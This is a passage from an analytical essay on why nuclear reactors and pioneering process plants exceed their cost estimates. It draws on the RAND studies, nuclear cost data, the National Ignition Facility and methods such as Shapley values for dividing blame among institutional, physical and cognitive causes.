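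In the 1990s American officials tried to solve the problem with a single licence, which the regulator grants before construction based on a complete design. According to IFP, this has so far backfired, because any change to the approved design requires further approval, and the first designs built this way needed many changes on site.

### Paperwork for ordinary parts

Quality assurance is the system of tests and records meant to show that each safety-related part is the right one, in the right place and free of defects. At Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, workers who found two components in each other's way had to document the clash, refer it to an engineer, and wait for a new drawing and its approval before they could move one. This happened thousands of times, and each time the crew went to another job and came back days or weeks later.

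Nuclear quality control can make even ordinary parts expensive. The reinforcing steel in nuclear concrete is the same material used in other construction, but IFP cites an estimate that quality control accounts for 23% of the cost of a nuclear plant's concrete and 41% of the cost of its structural steel. For some components, the nuclear-grade version costs fifty times as much as the industrial one. Many manufacturers don't think the paperwork is worth the trouble, so the remaining suppliers face less competition.

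A 1980 survey of workers on American nuclear sites suggests that waiting for inspectors accounted for a fairly small part of the time they lost. Workers lost about 30 hours of a 40-hour week, including 11 to missing materials and tools, 8 to crowding and coordination with other crews, almost 6 to redoing work, and 2.6 to inspection delays. Quality rules may have contributed to the missing materials, because only approved suppliers could provide them, but the survey did not identify what caused the shortages.

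### Lost suppliers and skills

When orders stop, experienced workers retire and manufacturers let their nuclear certificates lapse. The builders of the next project then have to train replacements during construction. Nuclear concrete often causes problems because its reinforcing bars are so closely packed. Bad concrete delayed Olkiluoto 3 in Finland by nine months, and trouble with reinforcing bars delayed the V.C. Summer project in South Carolina by about four.

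*Unlocking Reductions in the Construction Costs of Nuclear* (2020), from the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency, reports that one-off expenses, including design, testing, licensing and supplier training, can add 30–35% to the cost of a first reactor before interest. Some of these expenses arise because the design is new, but a country that has stopped building reactors must also pay to rebuild its nuclear industry.

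Nobody has cleanly separated those two costs. The recent American, French and Finnish projects used new designs and also followed long gaps in construction, so either could explain their difficulties. Older data offer some evidence that experience saves money. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff found that cost before interest fell by 7% each time the firm designing a plant doubled the number it had built.

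### Contracts that put risk in the wrong place

Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor pays for overruns, so it charges extra in advance. If a main contractor, a subcontractor and a supplier each add 15% for the same risk, the price rises by 52%. The NEA cites a University of Chicago study that found that these compounded allowances made up a large part of the cost increase in recent American projects.

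If the allowance is too small, the contractor can fail. Westinghouse's contracts for two American plants left it liable for overruns, and it filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. Reuters' *How two cutting edge U.S. nuclear projects bankrupted Westinghouse* (2017) reports that the company had misjudged how long the work would take and that the overruns came to an estimated $13 billion. The misjudgement was a cognitive cause, but the contracts put the loss on a company that could not bear it and that both projects needed.

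The alternative is a cost-plus contract, under which the owner pays whatever the work costs plus a profit. This protects the contractor but gives it little reason to save money. Komanoff noted that changing rules pushed utilities towards such contracts, because nobody could fix a price for work that was still changing. A study by the US Energy Information Administration found that costs before interest were 35% lower when the owner managed construction itself. But owners did so for only 18 of the 67 reactors in the sample, and they may have been more capable than the rest.

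### The cost of capital during delay

During construction, an owner pays interest on money it has already spent, and the plant earns nothing. The NEA calculates that at a 7% cost of capital, interest makes up about 19% of the total investment if construction takes five years and 32% if it takes ten. For a plant with $5 billion of other costs, interest would be about $1.2 billion in the first case and $2.4 billion in the second. At 3%, interest would be only 15% of the total even if construction took ten years, a smaller share than for five years at 7%.

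Delay also raises other costs, because cranes and supervisors stay on site even when work has stalled. Lenders who see a record of delays charge the next project more. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, interest made up about 35% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun a decade later. High interest rates across the economy explain part of this increase. The researchers left interest out of their cost breakdown, so the 72% figure doesn't include the cost of finance.

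The interest rate is an institutional cause, but it raises the cost of delays from any source. If a valve fails in testing, the delay to fix it costs more when interest rates are high.

### Who causes the extra cost and who receives it

An error in one company's drawings can raise the owner's bills from several others. If a supplier finds the error and sends the drawing back, its factory may sit idle while the installation crew waits. The owner then pays the designers to correct their mistake, the supplier and the crew for lost time, and the bank for the extra interest.

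Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) modeled this process in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*. They started with two typical American plants of 1987 from the government database. One, representing the better projects, cost $1.46 billion before interest and took 72 months to build. The other, representing the median project, cost $2.53 billion before interest and took 98 months. With interest, the gap is $1.31 billion. They call this gap an overrun, but "excess cost" is a better term because neither figure is a budget that an owner approved.

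In the model, rework accounts for 48% of the gap, low productivity for 30%, late deliveries for 4%, and the interest on all of these for 18%. The model then divides the gap among five parties.

| Party | Share of extra cost caused | Share of extra cost received as payment | Share of delay caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and management team | 41% | 38% | 28% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26% | 31% | 19% |
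| Nuclear regulator | 22% | 0% | 13% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11% | 13% | 40% |
| Creditors | 0% | 18% | 0% |

These shares depend heavily on assumptions. The model sets labour productivity at the median plant to 75% of that at the better one. It uses the 1980 survey to divide blame for lost hours, and where several parties could be responsible, it takes the midpoint of the possible range. It attributes every late delivery to equipment suppliers. The interest rate is 4%, which the researchers acknowledge is far below 1980s rates. A higher rate would generally increase the creditors' share.

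The regulator's share is the least well supported. The researchers chose levels of competence for the designers and subcontractors, worked out how much rework each would cause, and attributed the remaining rework to unfinished design. They assigned all of that remainder to the regulator because rules changed so often at the time, which accounts for about 17 of the regulator's 22 percentage points. The first version of the model, which Forsyth and colleagues released in January 2026, included only the other four parties.

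The 22% also doesn't measure the total cost of regulation. Both plants entered service in the same year under the same regulator, so any expense the rules imposed on both cancels out.

The point about contracts is more robust. Creditors receive money for delays they did not cause, and the regulator causes costs without being paid for them, so the other parties' payments will almost never match the costs they caused. Under a fixed-price contract in the model, other parties' mistakes cost the subcontractors $61 million in profit and the suppliers $22 million. Companies in that position have good reason to sue, and lawsuits can cause further delay.

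### What counts as an indirect cost

The 72% figure is the share of the cost increase recorded as indirect costs, and its most common misuse is to treat it as the share that regulation caused. Indirect costs include the time engineers spend answering an inspector's questions, but also the time they spend correcting a colleague's mistake or finishing drawings that should have been ready before construction began. They also include payroll taxes and insurance, which rise with hours worked, whatever the reason for the extra hours. At Darlington in Ontario, OPG blames its delay on unfinished engineering, which would also count as an indirect cost.

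Defenders of the institutional case can cite the people who compiled the database, who in 1988 blamed the increase on a growing number of rules and standards, owners' reactions to them, constant redesign, rigid quality requirements, preoccupation with inspections, and the resulting low morale. They knew the industry well, but they worked for an engineering firm, which had reason to blame outsiders. They also listed too little time between design and construction, a problem owners could have corrected themselves.

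Changing rules could also explain much of the time that workers lost waiting for materials and for each other. When a new requirement alters the order of work, deliveries arrive at the wrong time and crews get in each other's way. Komanoff described this happening in the 1970s. However, the better projects of 1987 cost 42% less than the median project under the same regulator, so the difference must have come largely from how owners and contractors ran the work, or from luck with sites and suppliers. Poor organisation is still an institutional cause, but relaxing the rules would not necessarily fix it. The NEA concludes that the causes are so entangled that estimating how much each contributed takes some "intuitive judgement".

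Institutions may also explain high costs better than they explain overruns. At two recent American projects, workers installed steel at a third to a quarter of the rate that industry guidelines assume, and concrete at an eighth to a thirteenth. After Three Mile Island, builders were already working two to three times more slowly than the guidelines assume. Rules and poor organisation may well have slowed the work, but estimators who kept using the guideline rates were ignoring available evidence, so the cause of the resulting overrun was at least partly cognitive.

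### What the rules bought

Some of the extra spending improved safety. Early American rules left out serious hazards. Designers did not consider earthquakes until a utility proposed a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, near the San Andreas fault. Tornado standards came only after an application to build in a tornado-prone area. Experts thought a meltdown was extremely unlikely, yet one occurred at Three Mile Island after relatively few years of reactor operation.

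The Breakthrough Institute replies that reactors were already very safe. People living within 50 miles of Three Mile Island received an average dose of about two millirem, which the Institute puts at roughly a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, even though the plant lacked the safety systems that regulators later required. This is good evidence that the existing containment worked in that accident. But a single accident can't show how well older plants would have withstood a worse one, and many of the later rules were meant to guard against rare events.

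The timing of the rules is a stronger objection than their strictness. A pipe support that workers install, remove and replace is no safer than one installed to the same standard the first time. An earlier rule would therefore have provided the same safety without the cost of the second installation, though officials can't write a rule before they know about the hazard.

The US Navy's experience suggests that strict safety standards are compatible with falling costs. Like civilian regulators, the Navy aims to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, and its quality controls are very demanding. But it reuses reactor designs, settles requirements early and gives its suppliers steady work. IFP reports that the cost of the Navy's Virginia-class submarines fell from about $2.8 billion for the first to less than $2 billion for later ones, in 2004 dollars.

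Even so, the first Virginia-class submarine went 50% over budget. The Navy had experienced suppliers and had avoided untested technology, so changing rules and lost skills are unlikely to explain much of that overrun. Nuclear propulsion has also always cost the Navy more than conventional engines. Good institutions seem able to reduce the cost of later vessels, but they did not prevent an overrun on the first.

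Some rule changes also began with a technical discovery. Engineers could have studied earthquake risk before anyone proposed a reactor at Bodega Bay, so their failure to do so was cognitive. Three Mile Island is harder to classify, because some of its lessons may have been impossible to learn without running a reactor. Accountants would record the resulting redesign as engineering hours, and a cost study would probably attribute those hours to regulation, even where the original cause was physical.

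## The case that some facts appear only when the plant runs

Engineers designing a new kind of plant must predict how materials will behave in equipment that nobody has run. People who favour the physical explanation argue that some of these predictions will be wrong however careful the engineers are, and that only a test or the finished plant can expose the error. Much of their evidence comes from process plants, which turn raw materials into products such as plastics, fuels and refined metals in continuous steps. Companies build many of these plants, often combine old and new technology in the same one, and measure exactly how much each produces.

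In the late 1970s the US Department of Energy commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to find out why the estimated cost of making liquid fuel from coal and oil shale kept rising. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979) examined ten energy projects. Cost estimates had risen sharply for all ten, and three of the four plants that companies had built performed poorly.

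Ten projects were too few for statistics, so for *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (1981), Merrow, Phillips and Myers collected confidential records from 34 companies on 44 process plants in the United States and Canada, with about 400 items of information on each. Most of the plants contained some new technology, and a few standard ones served as a comparison. Forty had usable cost records, with 106 estimates in total, and 43 had usable production records.

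### How far the estimates fell short

The earliest estimates averaged 49% of the final cost, so a typical plant cost roughly twice what its planners first expected. Estimates improved as the engineering advanced, but at every stage the average fell below the range planners considered normal.

| When the company made the estimate | Number of estimates | Average estimate as a share of final cost | Range planners expected |
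|---|---|---|---|
| During research and development | 7 | 49% | 60–140% |
| Before the project was fully defined | 18 | 62% | 70–130% |
| At the end of project definition | 30 | 78% | 80–120% |
| With engineering under way | 27 | 83% | 90–110% |
| With engineering nearly complete | 24 | 93% | 95–105% |

These figures are in constant dollars and leave out the cost of events outside the project. They are also adjusted for cases where the owner decided to build a larger or smaller plant than the one in the estimate.

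Merrow and colleagues found that inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather, which companies often blamed for overruns, accounted for only about a quarter of the average shortfall. New regulations caused 11.2% of the shortfall, wrong inflation forecasts roughly a tenth, and strikes, weather and similar events 3.4%. The many new environmental and safety rules of the 1970s did make plants more expensive, but estimators had mostly anticipated them, so regulation mattered far less than the researchers had expected. American reactor builders had a harder time because their regulator kept changing requirements during construction.

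The other three-quarters of the shortfall is what remained after the researchers subtracted outside events, so along with any physical surprises it includes optimism, oversights and bad management, which they had no way to price. It probably includes little deliberate understatement ordered by managers, because the researchers dropped estimates that managers had rejected as too high and sent back for reduction. Those reduced figures usually turned out to be even further from the final cost. Most of the companies were also spending their own money, so they had less reason to understate costs than a city competing for a national grant, although a firm selling a new process still gains from a low figure.

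### An equation for the missing cost

To find out what the remaining shortfall depended on, the researchers fitted an equation that predicts the ratio of estimated to final cost. A ratio of 1 means that the estimate was right, and a ratio of 0.5 means that the plant cost twice as much. The equation uses these variables:

- **Unproven technology** is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes on steps nobody has used commercially.
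- **Impurities** is a score from 0 to 5 for how much trouble impurities caused while engineers were developing the process.
- **Complexity** is the number of linked steps in the plant.
- **Inclusiveness** is the percentage of three easily forgotten items that the estimate covers: land, initial stocks and spare parts, and staff costs before opening.
- **Project definition** runs from 2, for complete engineering and site information, to 8, for none. It combines a score for engineering with an average score for what planners know about the layout, the soil and groundwater, and the environmental and safety requirements.

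Poor definition does more damage while a process is still in research and development, so definition has a larger coefficient at that stage.

Many plants send unused material back to the start of the process, so impurities can build up. If one kilogram of a contaminant enters such a loop every hour, and operators drain off 5% of the circulating material each hour, the contaminant builds up to 20 kilograms, when as much leaves as enters. A laboratory test that uses fresh material each time will not reveal this build-up, which can corrode pipes and ruin the catalysts that speed up the reactions.

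The table applies the equation to an imaginary plant at two stages. In the first, the process is still in research and development, and the engineers have done some early design and site work. In the second, they have finished that work and demonstrated the process on a large scale, though not yet commercially.

| Variable | Value | Coefficient | Early estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
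| Constant | – | – | 1.122 | 1.122 |
| Unproven technology | 50% | −0.00297 | −0.149 | −0.149 |
| Impurities | 4 | −0.02125 | −0.085 | −0.085 |
| Complexity | 6 steps | −0.01137 | −0.068 | −0.068 |
| Inclusiveness | 33% | +0.00111 | +0.037 | +0.037 |
| Definition, process in development | 6 | −0.06361 | −0.382 | – |
| Definition, process demonstrated | 2 | −0.04011 | – | −0.080 |
| **Predicted ratio** | | | **0.475** | **0.777** |

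At the early stage, the plant should cost about 2.1 times its estimate. The equation's standard error is 0.083, so a final cost between 1.8 and 2.6 times the estimate would not be surprising. At the later stage, the multiple falls to about 1.29 because the estimate has risen. If the plant's final cost is $1 billion, the estimate rises from $475 million to $777 million, which is still $223 million too low.

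Part of the improvement comes from paperwork and part from running the process. Demonstrating the process but leaving the definition score at 6 would raise the ratio to 0.616, achieving nearly half of the total gain. In practice the two go together, and no project in the sample reached full definition while its process was still in development. Still, this suggests that some of what cost engineers call poor definition is missing knowledge of how the process behaves, which more design work would not have supplied.

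The missing $223 million is the cost that neither complete drawings nor a demonstration revealed. In the equation, it depends almost entirely on novelty, because the same plant with no unproven technology and no impurity problems would have a ratio of 1.01. Merrow and colleagues explain that companies using unproven technology often have to add equipment to remove impurities, switch to more expensive materials, or spend more to get the plant started. An engineer who orders a better alloy because the cheaper one corroded has learned a physical fact. But a new step also gives designers more chances to overlook something they could have worked out, and the equation can't separate the cost of those oversights from the cost of discoveries.

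### What the finished plants produced

Design faults that engineers miss on paper usually appear at start-up, when crews first run the plant with real materials at its working temperature and pressure. Construction rarely exposes them, so a plant's output is better evidence of physical causes than its cost, although a shortfall in output also depends on how much the designers promised.

Merrow and colleagues gave each plant six months to settle down, then measured its average production over the next six months as a percentage of design capacity. Planners usually assumed 85% to 95%. The 43 plants averaged 72%, and 22 of them fell short of 85%. Almost a quarter produced less than half their design capacity, and the owners of many of these later gave up on reaching it. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94%, compared with 66% for the rest.

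Poor output can hurt an owner as much as a cost overrun. In the study's example of a hypothetical $1.6 billion shale-oil plant, an owner who wants a 15% return can sell oil for less than $40 a barrel if the plant averages 85% of capacity. If it averages 50%, the owner has to charge more than $60.

Four variables explained 90% of the variation in output between plants. The equation starts at 85.8% of capacity and makes these adjustments:

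- It subtracts 9.7 points for each step that nobody has used commercially.
- It adds 0.33 points for each percentage point of the heat and mass balances that engineers took from earlier plants.
- It subtracts 4.1 points for each point on a scale from 0 to 5 of trouble with waste handling during development.
- It subtracts 17.9 points if the plant mainly processes or produces solids.

A mass balance accounts for all the material that enters and leaves each step, and a heat balance does the same for energy. The totals must match because matter and energy are conserved, but engineers can't work out from conservation alone how much of the raw material will react or which by-products will form. They take this information from an earlier plant if they can, and otherwise calculate it from chemical theory. They then use the balances to choose the size of every vessel, pump and pipe.

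An error in one step can restrict the whole plant. Suppose engineers calculate from theory that a reactor will turn 90 of the 100 tonnes of raw material it receives each hour into product. They build a separator that can remove the 10 tonnes left over. If the reactor converts only 80 tonnes, the separator receives 20, twice what it can handle. The operators have to halve the flow of raw material, and the plant makes 40 tonnes an hour instead of 90.

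The strength of this effect surprised the researchers. The number of new steps alone explained about 45% of the variation in output, and adding the balances raised the figure to 80%. They suspected that the position of a new step matters, because engineers can copy the balances for the steps before it from existing plants, but every step after it receives a flow that nobody has measured.

Once the researchers had allowed for these four features, they found no measurable effect from several others, including the plant's size, its total number of steps, and the number of proven steps connected for the first time. This favours the physical explanation, because size and complexity give managers many chances to make mistakes, but the poor results were associated with the untested steps and the calculated flows.

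The 90% figure is probably too high. The researchers compared at least 26 variables on only 43 plants and kept the four that worked best, which tends to make an equation fit those plants better than it would fit new ones. The scores for waste and impurities also came from engineers who already knew how their plants had turned out. An engineer who had spent a year unblocking a waste line might well recall more trouble during development than anyone noticed at the time. Engineers who scored projects still in development rarely disagreed by more than one point, but this doesn't show that their scores would have predicted the outcome.

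### Why solids cause so much trouble

Plants that handled solids averaged 49% of design capacity, against 84% for those that handled liquids and gases. Putting each group's averages into the equation gives a rough breakdown of the gap, with about 18 points due to handling solids. Another 14 come from the balances, because engineers could take only 26% of them from earlier plants when designing solids plants, against 69% for the others. Extra new steps and waste problems add about 5.

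A separate follow-up study from RAND, *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology* (Merrow, 1986), concluded that the main difficulties in solids processing were physical and mechanical rather than chemical. Materials blocked, wore away or corroded the equipment, and newer plants did no better than older ones.

Bell (2005), in *Challenges in the scale-up of particulate processes*, explains why powders and grains are hard to predict. The equations for a gas work as well for a large tank as for a flask, but a powder can lock together like a solid inside a silo, then trap air and pour out like a liquid. Its behaviour also depends on its history, because crystals grow, stick together and break as they pass through a plant. Small-scale tests can miss these changes. For example, a chemist who dries a sample on filter paper and moves it by hand doesn't learn whether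 it will block a conveyor.

Bell, an engineer at DuPont, describes a company that wanted to blow a hot, abrasive material through pipes instead of carrying it on mechanical conveyors. The equipment supplier tested the idea successfully, but at room temperature, in a pipe with a third of the necessary cross-section, and with a different type of joint. In the full-size system, pressure pulses forced the joints apart, and the leaking material quickly wore them away. After months of lost production, the company scrapped the system and installed mechanical conveyors.

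No one had seen those pulses in the supplier's test, so the fault was physical in the sense that somebody had to run the equipment to find it. But the company had planned a long trial beside its existing conveyors, then cancelled it because of cost and other priorities. The trial would probably have revealed the fault without crippling a new plant.

Some start-up failures come from facts that someone already knew, not from unknown physics. Bell also tells of a customer who ordered a mill to grind 100 kilograms of lead a minute. The supplier assumed a steady stream of pellets, but the customer, who was keeping the process secret, fed in a 30-kilogram chunk every 20 seconds, and the mill broke at once. The cause was cognitive, because the customer knew how the lead would be fed, even though the fault appeared only when the mill ran. A fault therefore cannot be classified only by when it appears.

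Merrow, who went on to run the consultancy Independent Project Analysis (IPA), reported newer data in 2000 on 508 plants from 1996 to 1998. According to Bell, plants fed with raw solids reached 77% of capacity in their first year, compared with less than 40% in RAND's solids research, but still did worse than plants fed with liquids and gases. Bell warns that the newer plants may have contained less new technology, so the improvement may not mean that engineers understand solids any better.

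No one has replaced RAND's original work either. In *Economic justification for particle technology* (2019), Bell, Hendrickson and colleagues proposed a broader successor because engineers were still citing 35-year-old results. *Industrial Needs in Solids Handling* (2022) reports that design methods have improved little in practice over 40 years and that many routine problems still require trial and error.

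However, *How to avoid building a full-scale pilot plant* argues that engineers can anticipate many blockages without a full-scale plant by measuring how a sample of the solid material flows under full-scale conditions, including how firmly it sets after standing still. Bell agrees that designers know how to stop material from forming an arch over a silo's outlet. But material can also form a stable vertical channel surrounded by stagnant material, and the two standard formulas for preventing this rarely give the same answer and sometimes require an outlet wider than the silo itself. A cheap test on a sample can therefore reveal some costly problems before the plant is built, but only where engineers know what to measure and how to use the result.

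### The National Ignition Facility

Process engineers often work without good theory, but the designers of the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California had some of the world's most advanced physics simulations. Their experiments still failed for a decade, which makes NIF the strongest case for the physical explanation.

NIF, a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cost $3.5 billion and opened in 2009, according to Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* (2012). It was built to achieve ignition, the point at which nuclear fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers to the target. The laser beams enter a metal cylinder a few millimetres wide and heat its inner walls, which give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a small capsule inside the cylinder, and the recoil crushes the frozen hydrogen fuel it holds.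 Fusion has to start in the hot centre of the fuel and spread to the colder, denser layer around it before the fuel flies apart.

Computer models, developed over years of lower-energy experiments, predicted that a laser pulse of 1.8 megajoules would be enough (Laser Focus World, *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?*). The predicted margin was large, with seven of eight early target designs yielding more than 5 megajoules in simulations (*Cloud and Microjet Mix*, 2022).

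The National Ignition Facility's campaign to reach ignition ended on 30 September 2012 without success. Laser Focus World reported that the best shots fell short by a factor of 3 to 10 and that the laser had compressed the fuel only half as much as necessary. Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* (2012) reports that the laboratory also missed an intermediate milestone.

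In *Detailed Implosion Modeling of DT-Layered Experiments on the National Ignition Facility*, Clark, Hinkel and colleagues (2012) simulated seven of the shots afterwards to check whether a weak laser or badly made capsules could explain the failure without any missing physics. They entered the measured roughness of each capsule and of the ice inside it, and adjusted the strength of the X-rays until the simulated capsule collapsed at the recorded speed and time. The simulations then matched most of the measurements, but still predicted five to ten times more fusion than the experiments produced.

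Mixing was part of the explanation. Tiny bumps on a capsule grow as it collapses, and cold shell material can reach the hot centre and cool it. Clark and colleagues found that the low yields better matched simulations in which these bumps grew much larger than expected. They had treated the thin plastic membrane that holds the capsule in place as a very minor disturbance because it had little effect in simulations, but later X-ray experiments showed that it was one of the main sources of distortion. The models also overestimated how hard the X-rays pushed on the capsule, and uneven X-rays squeezed it out of shape.

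As late as May 2016, the government agency in charge of NIF was still asking "if the NIF will be able to reach ignition in its current configuration", the American Institute of Physics reported. Researchers kept changing the experiment, strengthening the start of the laser pulse to make the collapse more stable, replacing the plastic capsules with diamond ones, and correcting the shape of the implosion. An experiment with a diamond capsule yielded 1.3 megajoules in August 2021. On 5 December 2022, with a thicker capsule and a more energetic pulse, the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and fusion released 3.15 megajoules.

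NIF had a working target before anyone could fully explain the errors in its models. For the target that yielded 1.3 megajoules, *Cloud and Microjet Mix* gives a calculated yield of 13.9 megajoules. That calculation treats the capsule as a perfect sphere, so it was bound to be too high, but the size of the gap shows how much the imperfections matter. NIF now reaches ignition routinely, yet *Resolving discrepancies in bang-time predictions for indirect-drive ICF experiments on the NIF* (2025) reports that researchers still have to enter less laser power than they measured to make a simulation match the timing of a real implosion. A series of simplified experiments ruled out one suspected cause, mixing between the gold walls and the material inside the cylinder.

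Ordinary planning problems also contributed to the missed deadline. When NIF opened, it lacked almost all the instruments it needed for ignition experiments, and installing and testing them took about half of the next three years. Managers could have allowed for this in the schedule. But the delay does not explain why the fuel, once the instruments were there to observe it, produced so much less energy than the models predicted. In July 2012, outside reviewers warned that the laboratory would almost certainly miss its deadline, but by then the experiments had been failing for a year.

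### Predictable overruns from unpredictable faults

RAND's results can also support the view that estimates are wrong from the start. If an estimator can use facts available early in a project to predict a ratio of estimated to actual cost of 0.475, the estimator can double the budget without knowing which pipe will corrode. This is close to reference class forecasting, except that it adjusts for how new each plant's technology is. On this reading, the overrun has a cognitive cause even when the added cost comes from a physical problem such as corrosion.

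The companies' record gives this reading some support. Merrow and colleagues found no improvement in estimates over roughly 12 years. Many companies kept poor records of past projects or treated each failure as a one-off. After a fault appeared, someone could usually explain why it should have been obvious ("Everybody knows that stuff turns into concrete"). Such explanations don't show whether anyone could have predicted the fault, but a company that kept hearing them had good reason to expect another.

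It is less clear that an individual estimator could have known how much to add. The equation did not exist before 1981, and producing it required confidential data from 34 companies. A company that built one pioneering plant every few years could have learned that its estimates were too low, but not how the error depended on impurities or unproven steps. Part of the ignorance was therefore institutional, because the company's competitors had the missing records and no reason to share them.

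Some managers also allowed for cost overruns by requiring plants with unproven technology to promise an annual after-tax return of 25% to 40%. A plant expected to earn $30 million a year on a $100 million investment would still return 15% if its cost doubled. An owner who expects such an overrun may approve a low estimate without believing it, so an overrun does not prove that the people in charge were deceived. The high threshold is a crude remedy, though, because it is the same for a plant with one new step as for a plant with five.

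Overconfidence can also lead a company to skip the tests that would find a fault cheaply. Bell says that engineers often decide against a pilot plant, a small working version of the process, because they think they can beat the odds or don't want to look timid. Others have a better reason, which is that a pilot can cost millions of dollars and take so long that the market for the product disappears. Planners also tend to allow extra time for only one new step even when there are several, as though crews could fix them all at once. But in a plant that processes solids, a crew often can't adjust one step until the step before it works properly.

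A pilot plant helps only if it resembles the commercial plant. Merrow and colleagues found no link between building test facilities and getting better results, though gaps in their data made the comparison weak. They advised companies to test new technology with equipment as large as the commercial plant's. A test at that scale begins to cost as much as a first-of-a-kind project.

Even when owners expect trouble, someone has to find and fix each fault. Hess (1985) concluded in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities* that this typically takes four or five years in an innovative process plant. The next plant of the same kind should perform much better, because its steps are no longer new and its engineers can use measured balances. But they will have those measurements only if they wait for the first plant to run before they finish designing the second.

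## Whether each cause can be given a share

Shares of blame add up to 100% only when the effects of the causes add, and the causes of high costs often multiply each other's effects. Comparing such shares is therefore an unreliable way to find which kind of cause is largest. People who blame institutions can point out that indirect costs made up 72% of the rise in American reactor costs, for example, and RAND's researchers attributed about a quarter of the shortfall in estimates for process plants to outside events.

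### Delay and interest

A hypothetical plant costs $10 billion before interest. The owner borrows and spends the money evenly over T years and repays nothing until the plant opens. If the yearly interest rate is r, a dollar borrowed on the first day grows to e^(rT) dollars by opening day, where e is about 2.718, while a dollar borrowed on the last day doesn't grow. The average borrowed dollar grows to (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT) dollars. At 3% for five years, rT is 0.15 and the multiplier is 1.079, so the plant costs $10.79 billion with interest.

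| Construction time | Total cost at 3% interest | Total cost at 7% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $10.79 billion | $11.97 billion |
| 10 years | $11.66 billion | $14.48 billion |

Suppose the owner planned for five years of construction at 3% interest, but the work took ten years and lenders charged 7%. The cost rose by $3.69 billion. If the plant had opened on time at the higher rate, it would have cost $11.97 billion, so removing the delay would save $2.51 billion, or 68% of the rise. If it had opened just as late but with 3% loans, it would have cost $11.66 billion, so removing the rate increase would save $2.82 billion, or 76%. The two savings add up to 144% of the rise.

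Both percentages are correct because an extra year costs more when interest is high, and an extra point of interest costs more when the work takes longer. Starting from the original plan, the delay alone would have added $0.87 billion and the higher interest rate alone $1.18 billion. The other $1.64 billion, or 44% of the rise, appears only when both are present. Removing either cause would remove this amount, so the two percentages count it twice and add up to 144%.

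The savings from removing each cause alone can also add up to less than 100% of the overrun. Suppose a reactor's drawings and its cooling-water tunnel both run a year late, and the plant needs both to open. Removing only one delay saves no time, because the other still holds up the opening, but removing both saves a year.

### Attempts to divide the blame

Kenneth Rothman, an American epidemiologist, explained in 1976 why such percentages need not add up to 100. He defined a sufficient cause as a set of conditions that together make an outcome inevitable, and called each condition a component. A plant might open a year late because a valve failed in testing, only one factory could replace it, and the schedule left no time for repairs. These components are physical, institutional and cognitive, respectively, and the plant would have opened on time if any one of them had been absent. Each is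 therefore responsible for the whole delay, and the shares add up to 300%.

Rothman's model also explains why the same fault matters more in some places than in others. If ten factories make the valve, a failure may delay the project by a week. But the model covers outcomes that either happen or don't, such as a disease, whereas costs can rise by any amount. It also gives no method for dividing one plant's lost year among the component causes, because it implies that no division is correct.

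Richard Lewontin, an American geneticist, made a related argument in 1974 about attempts to say how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from environment. He wrote that if two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks.

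Lewontin also showed that statistical shares depend on which cases the researcher studies. In a country where every owner borrows at 7%, a statistician comparing otherwise identical plants would attribute 100% of the variation in cost to delay, because only construction time differs. In a country where every plant takes ten years but interest rates differ, the same method would attribute 100% to the cost of capital, even though the formula for interest is the same in both countries.

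Under his argument, we can still give some causes a percentage. If an estimator forgets $50 million for land and $100 million for spare parts, the two omissions add up, and the land accounts for a third of the error. We can also calculate what would happen if one particular thing changed.

The Shapley value does produce shares that add up to 100%. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group of players who earn more together than apart. Each cause's share is the average of what it adds when the causes are introduced one at a time, in every possible order. The delay adds $0.87 billion if it comes first and $2.51 billion if it comes second, so its share is $1.69 billion, or 46% of the rise. More expensive capital gets the other $2.00 billion, or 54%.

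| Measure | Delay | Dearer capital | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the cause to the original plan | 24% | 32% | 56% |
| Removing the cause from the actual outcome | 68% | 76% | 144% |
| Shapley value | 46% | 54% | 100% |

The logarithmic method that Eash-Gates and colleagues used for the containment building gives almost the same answer here. The product rT rose from 0.15 to 0.70. On a logarithmic scale, the doubled construction time accounts for 45% of that rise and the higher interest rate for 55%.

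The Shapley value depends on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose a loss occurs only when a component fails and an institution responds badly. Each cause gets 50%. If the analyst divides the bad response into a slow regulator and a rigid contract, both necessary for the loss, each of the three causes gets a third. The institutional share rises from 50% to 67%, although nothing about the project has changed. The method is a reasonable way to split a bill between parties who have agreed on the list of causes, but they often dispute that list.

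### Savings and fair shares

A superintelligent designer, meaning a hypothetical AI far better than the best human engineers but without control of lenders, laws or factories, might find a way to build the plant in five years instead of ten. If lenders still charged 7%, the owner would save $2.51 billion. The delay's fair share, $1.69 billion, is a third less than that. If a government had already guaranteed the loans and brought the rate down to 3%, the same redesign would save only $0.87 billion, about half the fair share.

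Working out what a designer could remove therefore requires the removal figure and a statement of what stays the same. The fair share is unsuitable because it averages over situations that the designer isn't in. People make the mistake of adding removal figures together, but a designer who saves 68% of the rise and a finance minister who saves 76% can't save 144% between them.

The causes may also influence each other. Since lenders charge more after a record of delays, a designer who reliably shortened construction might eventually bring interest rates down too. The owner could then save up to the full $3.69 billion, even though the designer had no power over the banks.

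### Causes behind causes

Even where causes simply add, each has an earlier cause behind it, so its category depends on how far back the analyst traces. If a pipe cracks because its alloy corrodes unexpectedly, the cause looks physical. But it looks cognitive if engineers skipped the test that would have revealed the corrosion because they were overconfident, and institutional if they skipped it because a lender's deadline left no time.

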